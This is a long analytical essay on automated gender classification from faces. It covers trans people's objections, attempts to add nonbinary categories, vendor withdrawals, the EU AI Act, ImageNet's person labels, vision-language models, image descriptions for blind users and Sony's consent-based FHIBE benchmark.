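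People also often get each other's gender wrong when they guess by looking. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) cites a survey in which 59 per cent of nonbinary people and 25 per cent of trans men and women said others misgendered them daily. But people can correct someone who misgenders them, whereas they may never learn that a camera has classified them. A company can also run the same classifier in thousands of places.

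Another reply is that developers could claim only to estimate how most people would read a face, as Clarifai did with "gender appearance", rather than to detect gender identity. This is more honest and avoids part of Keyes's objection, but the effects still depend on how the estimate is used. Some papers in Keyes's review propose cameras at toilets or changing rooms that alert staff when someone of the "wrong" gender enters. A guard who receives that alert will treat an estimate of appearance as a fact about the person. Greater accuracy would spare some trans women and men this encounter, but nonbinary people would still face it, as would women whose faces the software classifies as masculine.

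Greater accuracy could also put trans people at risk. Scheuerman and colleagues warn that software trained to recognise them, even for a good purpose, could out them or help someone exclude them. They recommend that programmers instead detect the feature they need. A lipstick advertiser, for instance, could look for make-up, which people of any gender wear.

For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people by telephone about gender classifiers. The researchers described possible uses in marketing, security and robots, and asked participants how they would feel if the software classified them correctly or incorrectly. All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to users. One of the three participants who worked in computing said "the very premise is flawed" and thought that no number of extra categories would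 make appearance a reliable guide to gender.

They disagreed about whether a machine's mistake would hurt more than a person's. Seven thought it would be worse, some because computers seem objective and others because it would add to the misgendering they already faced. Three expected no difference. The other three thought it would be easier to bear, and one imagined her reaction as "Oh, this machine is stupid".

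The participants were a small group of volunteers responding to imagined situations, so their answers cannot show how common such views are or how much harm a real classifier does. The answers do support Keyes's view that the objection goes beyond accuracy. Several participants called the practice non-consensual, and one suggested that a robot needing to address somebody should just ask for their name.

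### Attempts at repair

Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) proposed adding a nonbinary category in *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*. They started with a classifier that could answer only male or female. It was right 94 per cent of the time on a standard test, but 52 per cent of the time on a new set that included nonbinary people, because it misclassified all of them. They then collected about 2,000 photographs of 67 people from Wikipedia's list of people with nonbinary identities and retrained the software on half of the photographs. The best version correctly identified 91.97 per cent of the nonbinary test photographs, and its accuracy was 90 per cent on men and 89 per cent on women.

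The team measured fairness by dividing a classifier's lowest accuracy for any group by its highest, and counted any result below 80 per cent as unfair. The original classifier scored zero. The highest-scoring new version scored 98.46 per cent, with accuracies of 89.71 per cent for women and 91.11 per cent for men.

The data are too weak to support the idea that nonbinary people share a recognisable look. They cover 67 people, with about 30 pictures of each, so the software could have learned to recognise individuals. The paper describes how the images were divided between training and testing, but not whether each person's pictures all went into the same set. The sample pictures show Adore Delano, Aja and Courtney Act, all famous drag performers, so the software may partly have learned to recognise stage make-up or celebrity photography.

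Even if the software were as accurate elsewhere, most people it labelled nonbinary would probably be men or women. If 100 people in a crowd of 10,000 were nonbinary, and the software wrongly gave that label to 5 per cent of the others (about half its error rate for men and women), it would apply the label correctly to 92 people and wrongly to 495.

According to Biometric Update's *Research to improve facial biometrics-based gender classification LGBTQ inclusivity criticized*, Keyes also doubted that the research team had consulted anyone from the groups it meant to help, and said that the paper treated gender sometimes as fixed and visible and sometimes as dependent on context. The paper says that gender identity is not necessarily tied to appearance. The team also planned to publish its collection of nonbinary people's photographs, which would have made them available for other uses.

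A different approach gives trans people control of the classifier. In *Exploring a Makeup Support System for Transgender Passing*, Chong, Maudet and colleagues (2021) built a program in Tokyo that puts virtual make-up on a user's photograph. Passing means that strangers take a trans person for the gender they wish to present as. Many trans people do not want to pass, but most of the 15 trans people who tried the program considered passing important, often because it protected them from discrimination at work.

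The user chooses whether to pass as a man or a woman. The program then calculates

feedback = p′ − p

where p is the probability that a classifier assigns to the chosen gender before the make-up, and p′ is the probability afterwards. The score starts at zero and can range from −1 to 1. It rates the make-up and does not tell the user how well their bare face passes. The program also searches for combinations of colours and shapes that raise the score and recommends five of them.

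On average, participants rated their agreement with the feedback at 4.8 out of 7 and the program's usefulness for exploring new styles at 5.3. None reported discomfort with the feedback, and six had already used gender classifiers voluntarily to see how software would classify them. One man liked being able to dismiss a bad result ("I can fault the machine instead of myself"), an option that people who had to ask friends or strangers for an opinion did not have.

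These participants differed from Hamidi's mainly in that they were responding to a program they had chosen to use, which ran on a local computer and shared their pictures with no outside company. But many objected to classifiers that other people had installed. One man was disappointed when a vending machine misgendered him before recommending a drink. Google Photos sorted one woman's pictures from before and after hormones into two different people, which she preferred. She said that if software could tell they showed the same person, so could a security camera, which she found "very threatening and scary".

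The team recruited participants with a poster in a gender clinic. The poster offered help in looking more feminine or masculine, so it probably attracted people who cared about passing. Each participant tried the program once, with a researcher present to explain it. The score also measures how make-up affects a classifier's output, which may differ from how it affects the judgment of people in the street. Seven participants wanted to see the raw value of p, their "passing" score, and the researchers worried about how a low score would affect them. Chong and colleagues call for long-term studies of the psychological effects before any release. They also insist on consent that users can withdraw, and warn that an employer could demand a minimum score from trans staff.

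Quaresmini and Zanotti would keep the classifier but let people correct it. Their program shows the user its answer and waits five seconds for a correction. The user can type "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and that answer is final. If the user types nothing, or a word that is not on the list, the program confirms its own label. Someone who entered "agender" would therefore get the program's label, at least until a programmer extended the list.

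The user still has to see the wrong label before correcting it. Treating silence as agreement is also hard to reconcile with informed consent, especially when someone has only five seconds to notice and respond. The method cannot help a passer-by classified by a hidden camera, and by the paper's own account it would realistically work only in apps on personal devices.

If the user's answer always overrides the classifier's label, a programmer could leave out the classifier and ask the user. The paper raises this objection itself. It treats the spread of gender classifiers as a fact and aims to make them less harmful, without defending their use. But the objection still applies to any app that can show a person a label and wait for an answer, since it could ask for their gender just as easily.

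A man might also lie to obtain something reserved for women. The two authors answer that nobody should use gender classification to decide who receives a service or an advantage. This would rule out gender checks at sign-up, such as those of the women's app Giggle. It would also rule out a scheme VentureBeat reported in Berlin, where some ticket machines used gender recognition to give women a discount on International Women's Day in 2019. A trans woman whom the machine classified as male would have paid more than other women.

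### Which companies withdrew the feature

The accuracy figures from 2019 describe products that have since changed or disappeared. In February 2020 Google replaced labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person" in its image-labelling service, explaining that appearance does not reveal a person's gender. IBM announced in June 2020 that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software.

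Microsoft withdrew its gender classifier in June 2022, along with features that estimated age and emotion and detected hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using it. The company said such features could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It kept some of the features for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people.

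Amazon kept its classifier, but tells customers in its documentation that the result describes how a face looks in one image and does not indicate gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor whom the software might classify as female because he is wearing a wig and earrings. Amazon advises against using the result to make decisions about a person's rights, privacy or access to services, and suggests using it for statistics about large groups instead. Amazon thereby accepts much of the criticism, but leaves it to customers to follow the advice. Face++ has also continued to offer gender classification.

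A company's withdrawal has limited effect because anyone can run free gender classifiers on their own computer without accepting a vendor's conditions. For example, DeepFace, a popular free program for analysing faces, includes a classifier that labels faces "Man" or "Woman".

### The European ban on biometric categorisation

In 2021 campaigners including the LGBT organisation All Out and the digital rights group Access Now asked the European Union to ban software that claims to recognise gender or sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans such software for sexual orientation but not for gender.

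Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by inferring their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include sex, gender or gender identity. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the Act's introductory text names sex first among its examples of what biometric categories can concern.

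Software that claimed to tell gay men from straight men by their faces would therefore be illegal. The ban does not cover software that sorts faces into men and women or, on the wording of the list, software that claims to pick out trans people. Being trans is not a matter of "sex life or sexual orientation", though a lawyer could try to bring such software under that category. The ban also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement.

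Other parts of the Act do apply to gender classifiers. The Act treats biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk, meaning that it is allowed but subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. Sex is a protected characteristic in European law, so a gender classifier will often count as high-risk. Organisations that use biometric categorisation must also tell the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting crime. The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes categorisation that is a minor and technically necessary part of another service, such as a filter that lets shoppers try on a product virtually.

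Data protection law may restrict more everyday uses. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a French railway company did not need to know whether its customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" in order to sell them tickets, and cited the risk of gender identity discrimination. The case concerned a web form, but a company that guessed the same information from a customer's face would have to explain why it needed the information and also justify processing the face.

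## Labels for people in photographs, from ImageNet to image-describing chatbots

ImageNet, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford introduced in 2009, was the most influential collection of labelled pictures for training software for about a decade. It grew to more than 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Most are for things such as objects, plants and animals, but 2,832 are for people.

### How ImageNet got its categories for people

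*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), by a team that includes some of ImageNet's makers, describes how they built the dataset. The makers took their categories from WordNet, a Princeton database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table, for example, is a kind of table. They entered each noun into several image search engines, in several languages, and saved the results. Only about a tenth of the results showed the right thing, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check them. Each worker saw a noun, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched. The makers added the pictures that enough workers had chosen to the dataset.

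The method works well for Burmese cats but badly for a word like "philanthropist", because search engines return pictures for almost any noun, and people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing. A search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume, since those are the most distinctive results, and the workers then confirm them. ImageNet's makers had removed nouns that WordNet marked as slurs or insults, but they missed many others.

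In *Excavating AI* (2019), the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen write that ImageNet's makers collected selfies and holiday pictures without their subjects' knowledge. Crawford and Paglen found a woman in a bikini labelled "slattern", a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", and a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a promotion doesn't change a person's face.

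The hierarchy divided adult bodies into male and female. It also had a category called "hermaphrodite", an outdated and often offensive word for intersex people, whose bodies do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. This category came under "bisexual", which came under "sensualist", so the hierarchy treated a physical trait as a matter of sexuality and character. One picture in the category showed the actor Sigourney Weaver.

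### What ImageNet Roulette exposed

In September 2019 Crawford and Paglen put ImageNet Roulette online, using a classifier trained only on ImageNet's person categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a detector found any faces and the classifier labelled each one. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System*, it labelled John F. Kennedy "politician" and the journalist Diane Sawyer "newsreader". Some other labels were insults from the dataset, as Crawford and Paglen intended. Paglen's page on *ImageNet Roulette* calls the project a provocation.

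The project drew attention to labels that had been public for ten years. It is weaker evidence about everyday products, because a classifier trained only on person categories must assign one to every face, however badly they all fit. Most researchers also worked with a smaller set of 1,000 ImageNet categories, made for an annual competition. Only three of those were for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

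Crawford and Paglen also faced a complaint about consent over their exhibition *Training Humans*, in Milan, which displayed faces from several training datasets. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) accuses them of a double standard for showing private individuals without their informed consent. Michael Lyons helped create one of the datasets, which consists of photographs of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions for research. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he objects that the exhibition used more than a hundred of these pictures and that their essay misdescribed them. His point about consent is fair, since posing for research is different from agreeing to be shown in a gallery, but it does not affect what Crawford and Paglen found in ImageNet.

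### What the ImageNet team removed

The ImageNet team started its own review in autumn 2018 and submitted its paper in August 2019, so Roulette cannot have prompted the review. The Art Newspaper (2019) quotes Crawford and Paglen welcoming the planned removals as a first step but doubting that "technical de-biasing" would solve the deeper problems.

In the first stage, 12 graduate students marked each category as offensive, sensitive or safe, and rejected any they had doubts about. "Sensitive" words were those that could offend if misapplied, and the instructions gave "Woman" and "Transgender" as examples. In the second stage, Mechanical Turk workers rated from 1 to 5 how easily each remaining word brought an image to mind. The team recommended training software only on categories with an average rating of at least 4.

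| Judgment | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (offensive or sensitive) | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

By the team's own standards, more than nine in ten of the person categories were unsuitable. The second stage may still have been too lenient, because people can easily imagine some things that a photograph cannot show. "Daughter" scored 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, perhaps because raters thought of their own, but a photograph of a woman alone does not show whether she has a sibling. To catch careless raters, the team included ten words that it considered obviously easy to picture. One was "male, male person", although being able to picture a man does not mean being able to see a stranger's gender.

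A classifier's accuracy does not show that a category is visible. The team trained a neural network on 143 of the safe categories. It was right 63.8 per cent of the time on categories that were easy to picture and 53.0 per cent of the time on the others. But it scored 89 per cent on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts.

The team also paid workers to record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 of the remaining pictures. Workers could label gender as male, female or unsure. "Unsure" covered both unclear pictures and people with "diverse gender expression", but workers used it most for newborn babies and for scuba divers in masks. Yang and colleagues decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, because a wrong label could distress the person shown. They proposed a website that would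 remove pictures from a category until it had equal numbers of men and women, leaving the "unsure" group out of the balance.

ImageNet released the cleaned version in 2021, but few developers adopted it. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked 65 models from a popular software library, all trained on the full dataset or a large part of it. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 of the models came out after its release. Sixty-two used the 2011 version or a company's copy of it, including 32 that used Google's copy. The survey could not cover commercial systems whose makers keep their training data secret.

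The cleaned version also has problems. Luccioni and Crawford found that 25,593 pictures from deleted categories remained under other labels, some moved from "lover" to "bosom". "Friend" and "stranger" are still categories, though both depend on who is looking. The ImageNet team never obtained consent for any of the pictures.

### Google's decision to drop "man" and "woman"

In February 2020, Google removed gendered labels from Cloud Vision, the image-labelling service it sells to programmers. The company argued that appearance does not reveal gender. It also cited its principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias, according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, who had led the 2019 test of five services, welcomed the change, though he thought Google was also trying to set itself apart from its competitors.

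One objection is that such labels are right for most people. A newspaper sorting its picture archive might reasonably want them and accept a few mistakes, though the labels would be wrong more often for trans and nonbinary people.

Another objection is that a service can treat men and women differently without naming their gender. Biometric Update's *For image recognition systems the world still looks like daddy knows best* reports on a study of Cloud Vision's labels for members of the US Congress. The most common labels for men included "official" and "businessperson", while those for women included "smile", "chin", "hairstyle" and "girl". Of the 25 most common labels for women, 19 described their appearance. Google's new rule would remove "girl" but leave most of the rest. According to an article the researchers wrote for University College Dublin, services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft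 all labelled some congresswomen "girl", but none labelled a congressman "boy", even though the youngest man and the youngest woman were both 34.

Google's removal of gendered labels also affected its other labels for people. Barlas, Krahn and colleagues, in *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, sent the same 597 portraits to five services in 2018 and again in 2021. In 2021, Google no longer labelled the portraits by gender or age. It also didn't label any of them "person", although it had used that label in 2018 and had promised it as the replacement for gendered labels. New labels included "human body" and "mammal". The portraits were standardised and showed people in grey T-shirts, so Google may still have used "person" for other kinds of photograph.

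The other four services continued to use gendered labels. Barlas and colleagues counted a portrait as labelled female if it received more feminine labels than masculine ones, and as labelled male if it received more masculine ones. By this measure, Amazon's service labelled 87 per cent of the women as female in 2018 but only 43 per cent in 2021, while the share of men it labelled as male rose from 23 to 82 per cent. The researchers note that companies rarely announce such changes in detail. A customer who tested the service in 2018 could have relied on it for years without knowing that its errors had shifted from men to women.

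### From fixed categories to captions

Newer systems do not need a fixed list of categories. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) describes CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. CLIP turns a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, and its training makes the lists similar when the picture and text belong together. A user can then compare a photograph with any phrase. Some chatbots that read images connect a network like CLIP to a language model, which writes the description.

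Developers of image-describing chatbots can filter the training pictures or restrict the answers, but they have no fixed list of labels to cut, as ImageNet's developers did when they reduced 2,832 nouns for people to 158. The model learns its words for people from the text that accompanied the pictures, and it picks up the writers' habits. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites a 2022 study by Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP more readily applies the label "person" to white and male faces, and tends to mention race or gender for others. Older labelling services similarly treated men as the default. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a related bias in models shown pictures that leave a person's gender unclear.

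Models now also do labelling that ImageNet paid people to do. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examines who appears in a large web dataset used to train models like CLIP. The paper used several image-reading models to label three million cropped pictures of people as male, female or unclear, then trained a gender classifier on the results. It combined several models because the labels from any one could reflect that model's quirks. The paper states that its labels do not cover nonbinary people.

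### What current models answer about gender

Current models readily classify gender when a researcher asks them to. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that accept text, images and sound. The prompts allowed only two answers for gender, "male" and "female". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the dataset's label for 96.7 per cent of the people in one set of images and 97.5 per cent in another. In the first set it misclassified about seven of 120 women and one of 120 men. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 Multimodal scored 95.4 per cent on the first set but 48.8 per cent on the second, about the same as random guessing.

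None of the four models refused an image question or gave an invalid answer. The test permitted only two answers, so a model could avoid assigning a binary gender only by refusing. The scores do not measure accuracy for nonbinary people, and the results include no separate figures for trans people.

Offering "nonbinary" as an option may make little difference. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), researchers had a model called InternVL2-8B label 5,675,715 people in computer-generated pictures as "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear". It chose "nonbinary" 332 times, about once in 17,000. Generated people have no gender identity, so these labels cannot be right or wrong. The researchers also checked a sample of pictures in which the model had found nobody of recognisable gender. Most showed people in shadow, far away or out of focus,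 so the "unclear" labels cannot be read as a count of people who looked androgynous.

Tests on generated faces usually treat the gender word in the prompt as the correct answer. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated 26,400 faces from prompts that combined a word such as "unintelligent" or "happy" with a race and "man" or "woman". Three widely used gender classifiers misclassified the women more often than the men, especially when the prompt contained a negative word. The software apparently classified women's faces reliably as female only when they looked conventionally appealing.

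These tests use direct questions, so they don't show how often a chatbot mentions gender when somebody just asks it to describe a photograph. *Strike a POSE* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to describe generated pictures of people at work, covering details such as clothing, expression and gaze. The researchers asked about "perceived gender presentation" separately, but they also removed gendered words from the other descriptions before analysing them, which suggests that the model sometimes used such words without being asked about gender.

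Developers have set stricter rules for naming people than for describing them. OpenAI introduced image reading in GPT-4 in 2023. According to its system card (a document describing a model's risks and safeguards), the company had trained the model to refuse to identify people from their photographs. OpenAI had also added refusals for most requests to infer sensitive traits, but it left open whether models should be allowed to infer gender. Anthropic's 2024 guidance for Claude 3 also ruled out naming people in images.

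Such rules restrict a chatbot's answers without removing the underlying ability. Elobaid also showed the models pairs of faces, and Gemini correctly judged whether they belonged to the same person 90 per cent of the time. Sony and colleagues used the image-reading part of general-purpose models for face verification without further training. They report that it matched 96.77 per cent of genuine pairs on a standard test, with a false match rate of 1 per cent. That false match rate would be far too high for searching a police gallery, but these models were not built to recognise faces. The models could also predict gender with reasonably high accuracy when a simple classifier was added.

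### Describing people to blind users

When a description leaves out gender, as in "two people at a table," blind people miss part of the impression that sighted people immediately form of everyone in the photograph. OpenAI's system card reports that blind people who tested its image descriptions through the app Be My Eyes often wanted to know what faces looked like, including their own. Microsoft accepted a similar argument when it kept some face-analysis features for Seeing AI.

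The people in the pictures also have an interest in not being misgendered. Hamidi and colleagues' interviews showed how much this can matter to trans people, although the interviews were about classifiers in general, not tools for blind users.

For *It's Complicated* (2021), Cynthia Bennett and colleagues interviewed people who use screen readers, programs that read a screen's contents aloud, and who were also nonbinary, trans, Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. Participants valued descriptions of people's appearance but were wary of software that guessed at identity. When nobody knew how a person identified, describing visible features such as hair or skin tone was safer. These interviews are more useful evidence than a survey of either group alone, because the participants had to consider both hearing descriptions and being described.

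Facebook's automatic photo descriptions might mention a smile or a beard but left out gender and race. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021), Hanley, Barocas and colleagues compared this policy with the practice of museums, whose staff write descriptions by hand and can research how the person in a portrait identified. They concluded that automated descriptions could not easily avoid the conflict.

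Describing visible details seems the best default for software. "A person with long grey hair and a red dress" gives a blind listener some of the evidence a sighted viewer has, and leaves any guess about gender to them. But such descriptions take longer to hear, and the labels for members of Congress show that software may emphasise women's looks while labelling men by profession. Fair descriptions would need to include the same kinds of detail for everyone.

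A blind user who asks directly about someone's gender has a stronger claim to an answer. "Looks like a woman" gives the user the impression a sighted person might get, without presenting it as fact. If the app then discards the answer, the risk to the person described is much smaller than from a label that a company stores and reuses. People who post pictures of themselves on social media can avoid such guesses by writing their own descriptions.

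## A face dataset built with consent

Sony AI, a research division of the Japanese electronics company, spent three years finding out what it would take to get consent from the people in a face dataset. ImageNet's makers never asked for it, and the makers of larger face datasets could argue that asking was impractical. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, holds 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. According to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*, the pictures come from 81 jurisdictions, and everyone shown agreed to take part, was paid and described themselves.

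A benchmark is a set of examples for testing software. A developer might run a face detector on FHIBE's photographs and compare how often it misses people of different ages or skin tones. Alice Xiang, who led the project, says in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that developers used to face a catch-22, because checking their software for bias meant using pictures that others had gathered improperly. Some researchers still use such pictures. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) builds its test images from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild, two collections of faces from the internet.

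### How Sony recruited, informed and paid people

Nearly all the published detail about FHIBE comes from Sony. The fullest account is *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Sony chose four data companies from ten candidates, and these companies recruited the participants. Participants had to be adults. They also had to pass an English test, because the project's documents were all in English. They had two attempts to answer at least two of three multiple-choice questions correctly.

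Sony excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions and of four American states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington). The datasheet gives no reason for excluding the states. Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws on biometric data, and California has a broad privacy law, so their residents have some of the strongest legal rights in the US over data about their faces.

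The invitation said that photographs and personal details would be made public, but not names or email addresses. It also gave the pay range and warned that strangers might misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes or for political purposes. Participants then signed a form covering biometric information and the transfer of their data to countries with weaker data protection. An outside ethics board approved the project before collection began. The Wilmington team skipped this step when it took trans people's videos from YouTube.

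The data companies had to pay participants at least the local minimum wage for their time. Participants sent in their own photographs, about six for each main subject, and could use old ones, so the pictures date from 2011 to 2024.

Paying for photographs also gave people a reason to copy a stranger's pictures from the web and submit them as their own. Sony ran reverse image searches to catch this, but Hutiri and Hoag concede that such searches are not fully accurate for pictures of people. Asking for a driving licence might have caught more impostors, but the team decided against it to protect privacy, as Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) explains. A few people in the dataset may therefore never have consented.

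### Self-description and bystanders

Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality and skin tone, among other traits, and could decline to give their pronouns. Xiang told AIhub that the team did not collect gender identity or sex because these can be sensitive, whereas people more often share their pronouns publicly. One passage of the datasheet lists gender identity and biological sex among the traits people reported, but its detailed table includes pronouns and neither of those traits. Sony publishes the most sensitive answers, such as those on disability and pregnancy, only as totals.

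Other workers added labels that require no guess about identity, such as the outline of a body or the position of a nose, and marked any bystanders. Software then replaced each bystander's whole body with generated background, and reviewers checked the result. The team also removed number plates, name badges and lit phone screens, and replaced exact locations with the city and country.

### Differences between groups

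*FHIBE*, the team's summary of its results, reports that the systems tested, including some for face detection and verification, tended to work better for younger people and people with lighter skin, though the pattern varied with the system and the task. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, disproportionately gave toxic answers linking people of African ancestry with crime. The team also found that models associated African ancestry with rural settings, which one of its accounts attributes to BLIP-2 and another to CLIP, the model that compares pictures with phrases.

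The clearest finding about gender is that CLIP misgendered people based on their hairstyle and presentation. Self-reported pronouns make this error easier to detect than labels guessed by strangers, who might have made the same mistake.

FHIBE has an unusual mix of people. *SynthFaces* (2026) used a classifier to estimate race in five standard face benchmarks and found that 63 to 88 per cent of the pairs were White. FHIBE over-represents people of African and Asian ancestry and under-represents older people and people with lighter skin.

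A varied dataset can still have few people in each group. The team defined 1,234 combinations of identity and context, which average fewer than two people each. Its simpler plan of 50 groups gives about 40 people and 200 photographs per group. Comparing every photograph in a group with every photograph of other people in the same group yields roughly 20,000 pairs. If the software falsely matched one pair in a million, the expected number of false matches would be 0.02, so the test would almost certainly find none. Police searches of large galleries need false match rates far lower than that, and FHIBE is too small to compare such rates between groups.

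### People who use neither "he" nor "she"

Hutiri and Hoag describe FHIBE as roughly balanced on pronouns, but the datasheet gives no count of people who use pronouns other than "he" or "she". The plan apparently set no target for them. It combined age, pronouns and ancestry into 50 groups, which cannot be divided into three equal sets for "she", "he" and everyone else. For the workers who labelled the pictures, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) state in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* that anyone who chose both "she" and "he", or neither, counted as half a person in each of those two groups.

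Suppose 20 of the 1,981 participants used other pronouns. If a face detector worked for all 20, its true failure rate among people who use those pronouns could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a detector that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. More photographs of the same 20 people would help only a little. A test on 20 people could reveal a severe problem, such as a detector that missed half of them, but could not establish that software works equally well for nonbinary people.

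Pronouns also do not show who is trans. *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* (2025) found that 32 per cent of the trans and nonbinary young people surveyed used only "he" or only "she". Researchers using FHIBE cannot distinguish a trans woman who uses "she" from any other woman, so they cannot calculate an error rate for trans people.

Asking participants whether they are trans would fill this gap, but publishing the answer beside a face could expose them. Hutiri and Hoag warn that even pronouns could lead to discrimination in some countries. Someone who answers "prefer not to say" is safer, but developers cannot check how their software treats people like them. Sony could collect the answers and publish only group results, as it already does for disability, but outside developers could not run the comparison themselves.

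Trans people take part in research when researchers ask them properly. For *TMASC* (2026), a collection of voice recordings, transmasculine participants typed whatever words best described their gender, and many gave more than one. A face dataset could collect gender in the same way.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem with computer-generated faces. *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (2025) includes a "non-binary" category and reports that matching software did worst on the female faces. Its non-binary faces show what a computer produced for the word "non-binary", so the results do not measure how well the software works on nonbinary people. Real photographs do not guarantee better categories either. *FairLens* (2026), which tests models on 1,505 face images, has only two genders because its source data had only two.

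### Size and cost

Collecting FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, or $30 per published photograph. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to roughly $74 per photograph. Neither sum includes the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project.

The table applies the lower price to two bigger datasets. BUPT-BalancedFace is the training set used in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), and MegaFace is the University of Washington's collection of Flickr pictures.

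| Dataset | People | Images | Cost at $30 an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 | $0.3 million |
| BUPT-BalancedFace | over 28,000 | over 1.3 million | $39 million |
| MegaFace | about 672,000 | 4.7 million | $141 million |

These sums are probably too high, since a bigger project could reuse the same forms and software, and a training set would not need such detailed labels. A university laboratory still could not pay them, but a large technology company could, which weakens any claim by such a company that scraping is the only option. Wiebke Hutiri, who worked on the documentation, told Sony AI that AI is cheap because someone else pays the cost.

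FHIBE shows that consent is practical for a test set of about 10,000 images, but not that it is practical for training data. Its terms forbid using it for training, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. Xiang accepts that it is unclear whether the approach can scale. She hopes that developers will learn to train on less data while others find cheaper ways to collect it ethically.

Meta had already paid people to appear in its fairness dataset, Casual Conversations. *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (2023) gave that dataset the highest combined score of those it reviewed, but only 1.56 out of 5 for fairness, which suggests that the standard was low before FHIBE.

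### Withdrawal after training

A FHIBE participant can withdraw by email or through the website and keep the payment. Sony checks their identity and aims to act within 30 days. It then replaces their pictures, publishes a new version and emails everyone who downloaded the old one to tell them to delete it, but it relies on them to do so. The recipients of the Wilmington dataset who spoke to Keyes and Austin had never been told to delete anything in this way. Participants also had to accept that withdrawal would not affect publications, software or other technology that third parties had already derived from their data. Tiffany Georgievski, a lawyer on the project, summed up the promise as "You can take your data back", which is true of Sony's copy but less certain for copies held by others.

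Because FHIBE is for testing, a withdrawn photograph usually leaves behind only its small contribution to a score. A photograph's influence is much harder to remove if it was used for training. Each training photograph slightly changes a network's internal numbers, and those changes mix with the effects of every other photograph, so nobody can simply find one person's share and subtract it.

The sure remedy is to delete the person's photographs and retrain the network from scratch, but a developer who received requests every month might have to retrain every month. One way to reduce the work is to divide the training set into, say, 20 parts, train a separate network on each, and combine their answers. When someone withdraws, the developer then has to retrain only one of the 20. However, each network learns from fewer faces, so accuracy can suffer. Faster methods adjust the existing network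 until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the photographs, but it is hard to prove that no trace of them remains.

Regulators can take the more drastic step of ordering a company to delete its models. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had developed facial recognition models with its customers' photographs. Deletion works when a company lacked valid consent from the start, but it would be a strange response when one person withdraws from a dataset and the other participants are content to stay.

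### Payment, and people who never joined

Consent must be free as well as informed. Very low pay exploits people, but generous pay can persuade someone in need to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Sony's minimum-wage rule set a pay floor in each country. An hour's work could still earn much less in a poor country than in a rich one, although a deepfake would do the same damage in both. The large share of participants with African and Asian ancestry may partly reflect who needed the work. Hutiri and Hoag attribute the imbalance to crowdsourcing in general, and their figures can't show whether financial need contributed.

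Letting people keep their payment if they withdraw removes one pressure to stay in the dataset. A participant who later transitions, for example, could ask Sony to delete an old portrait without repaying anything.

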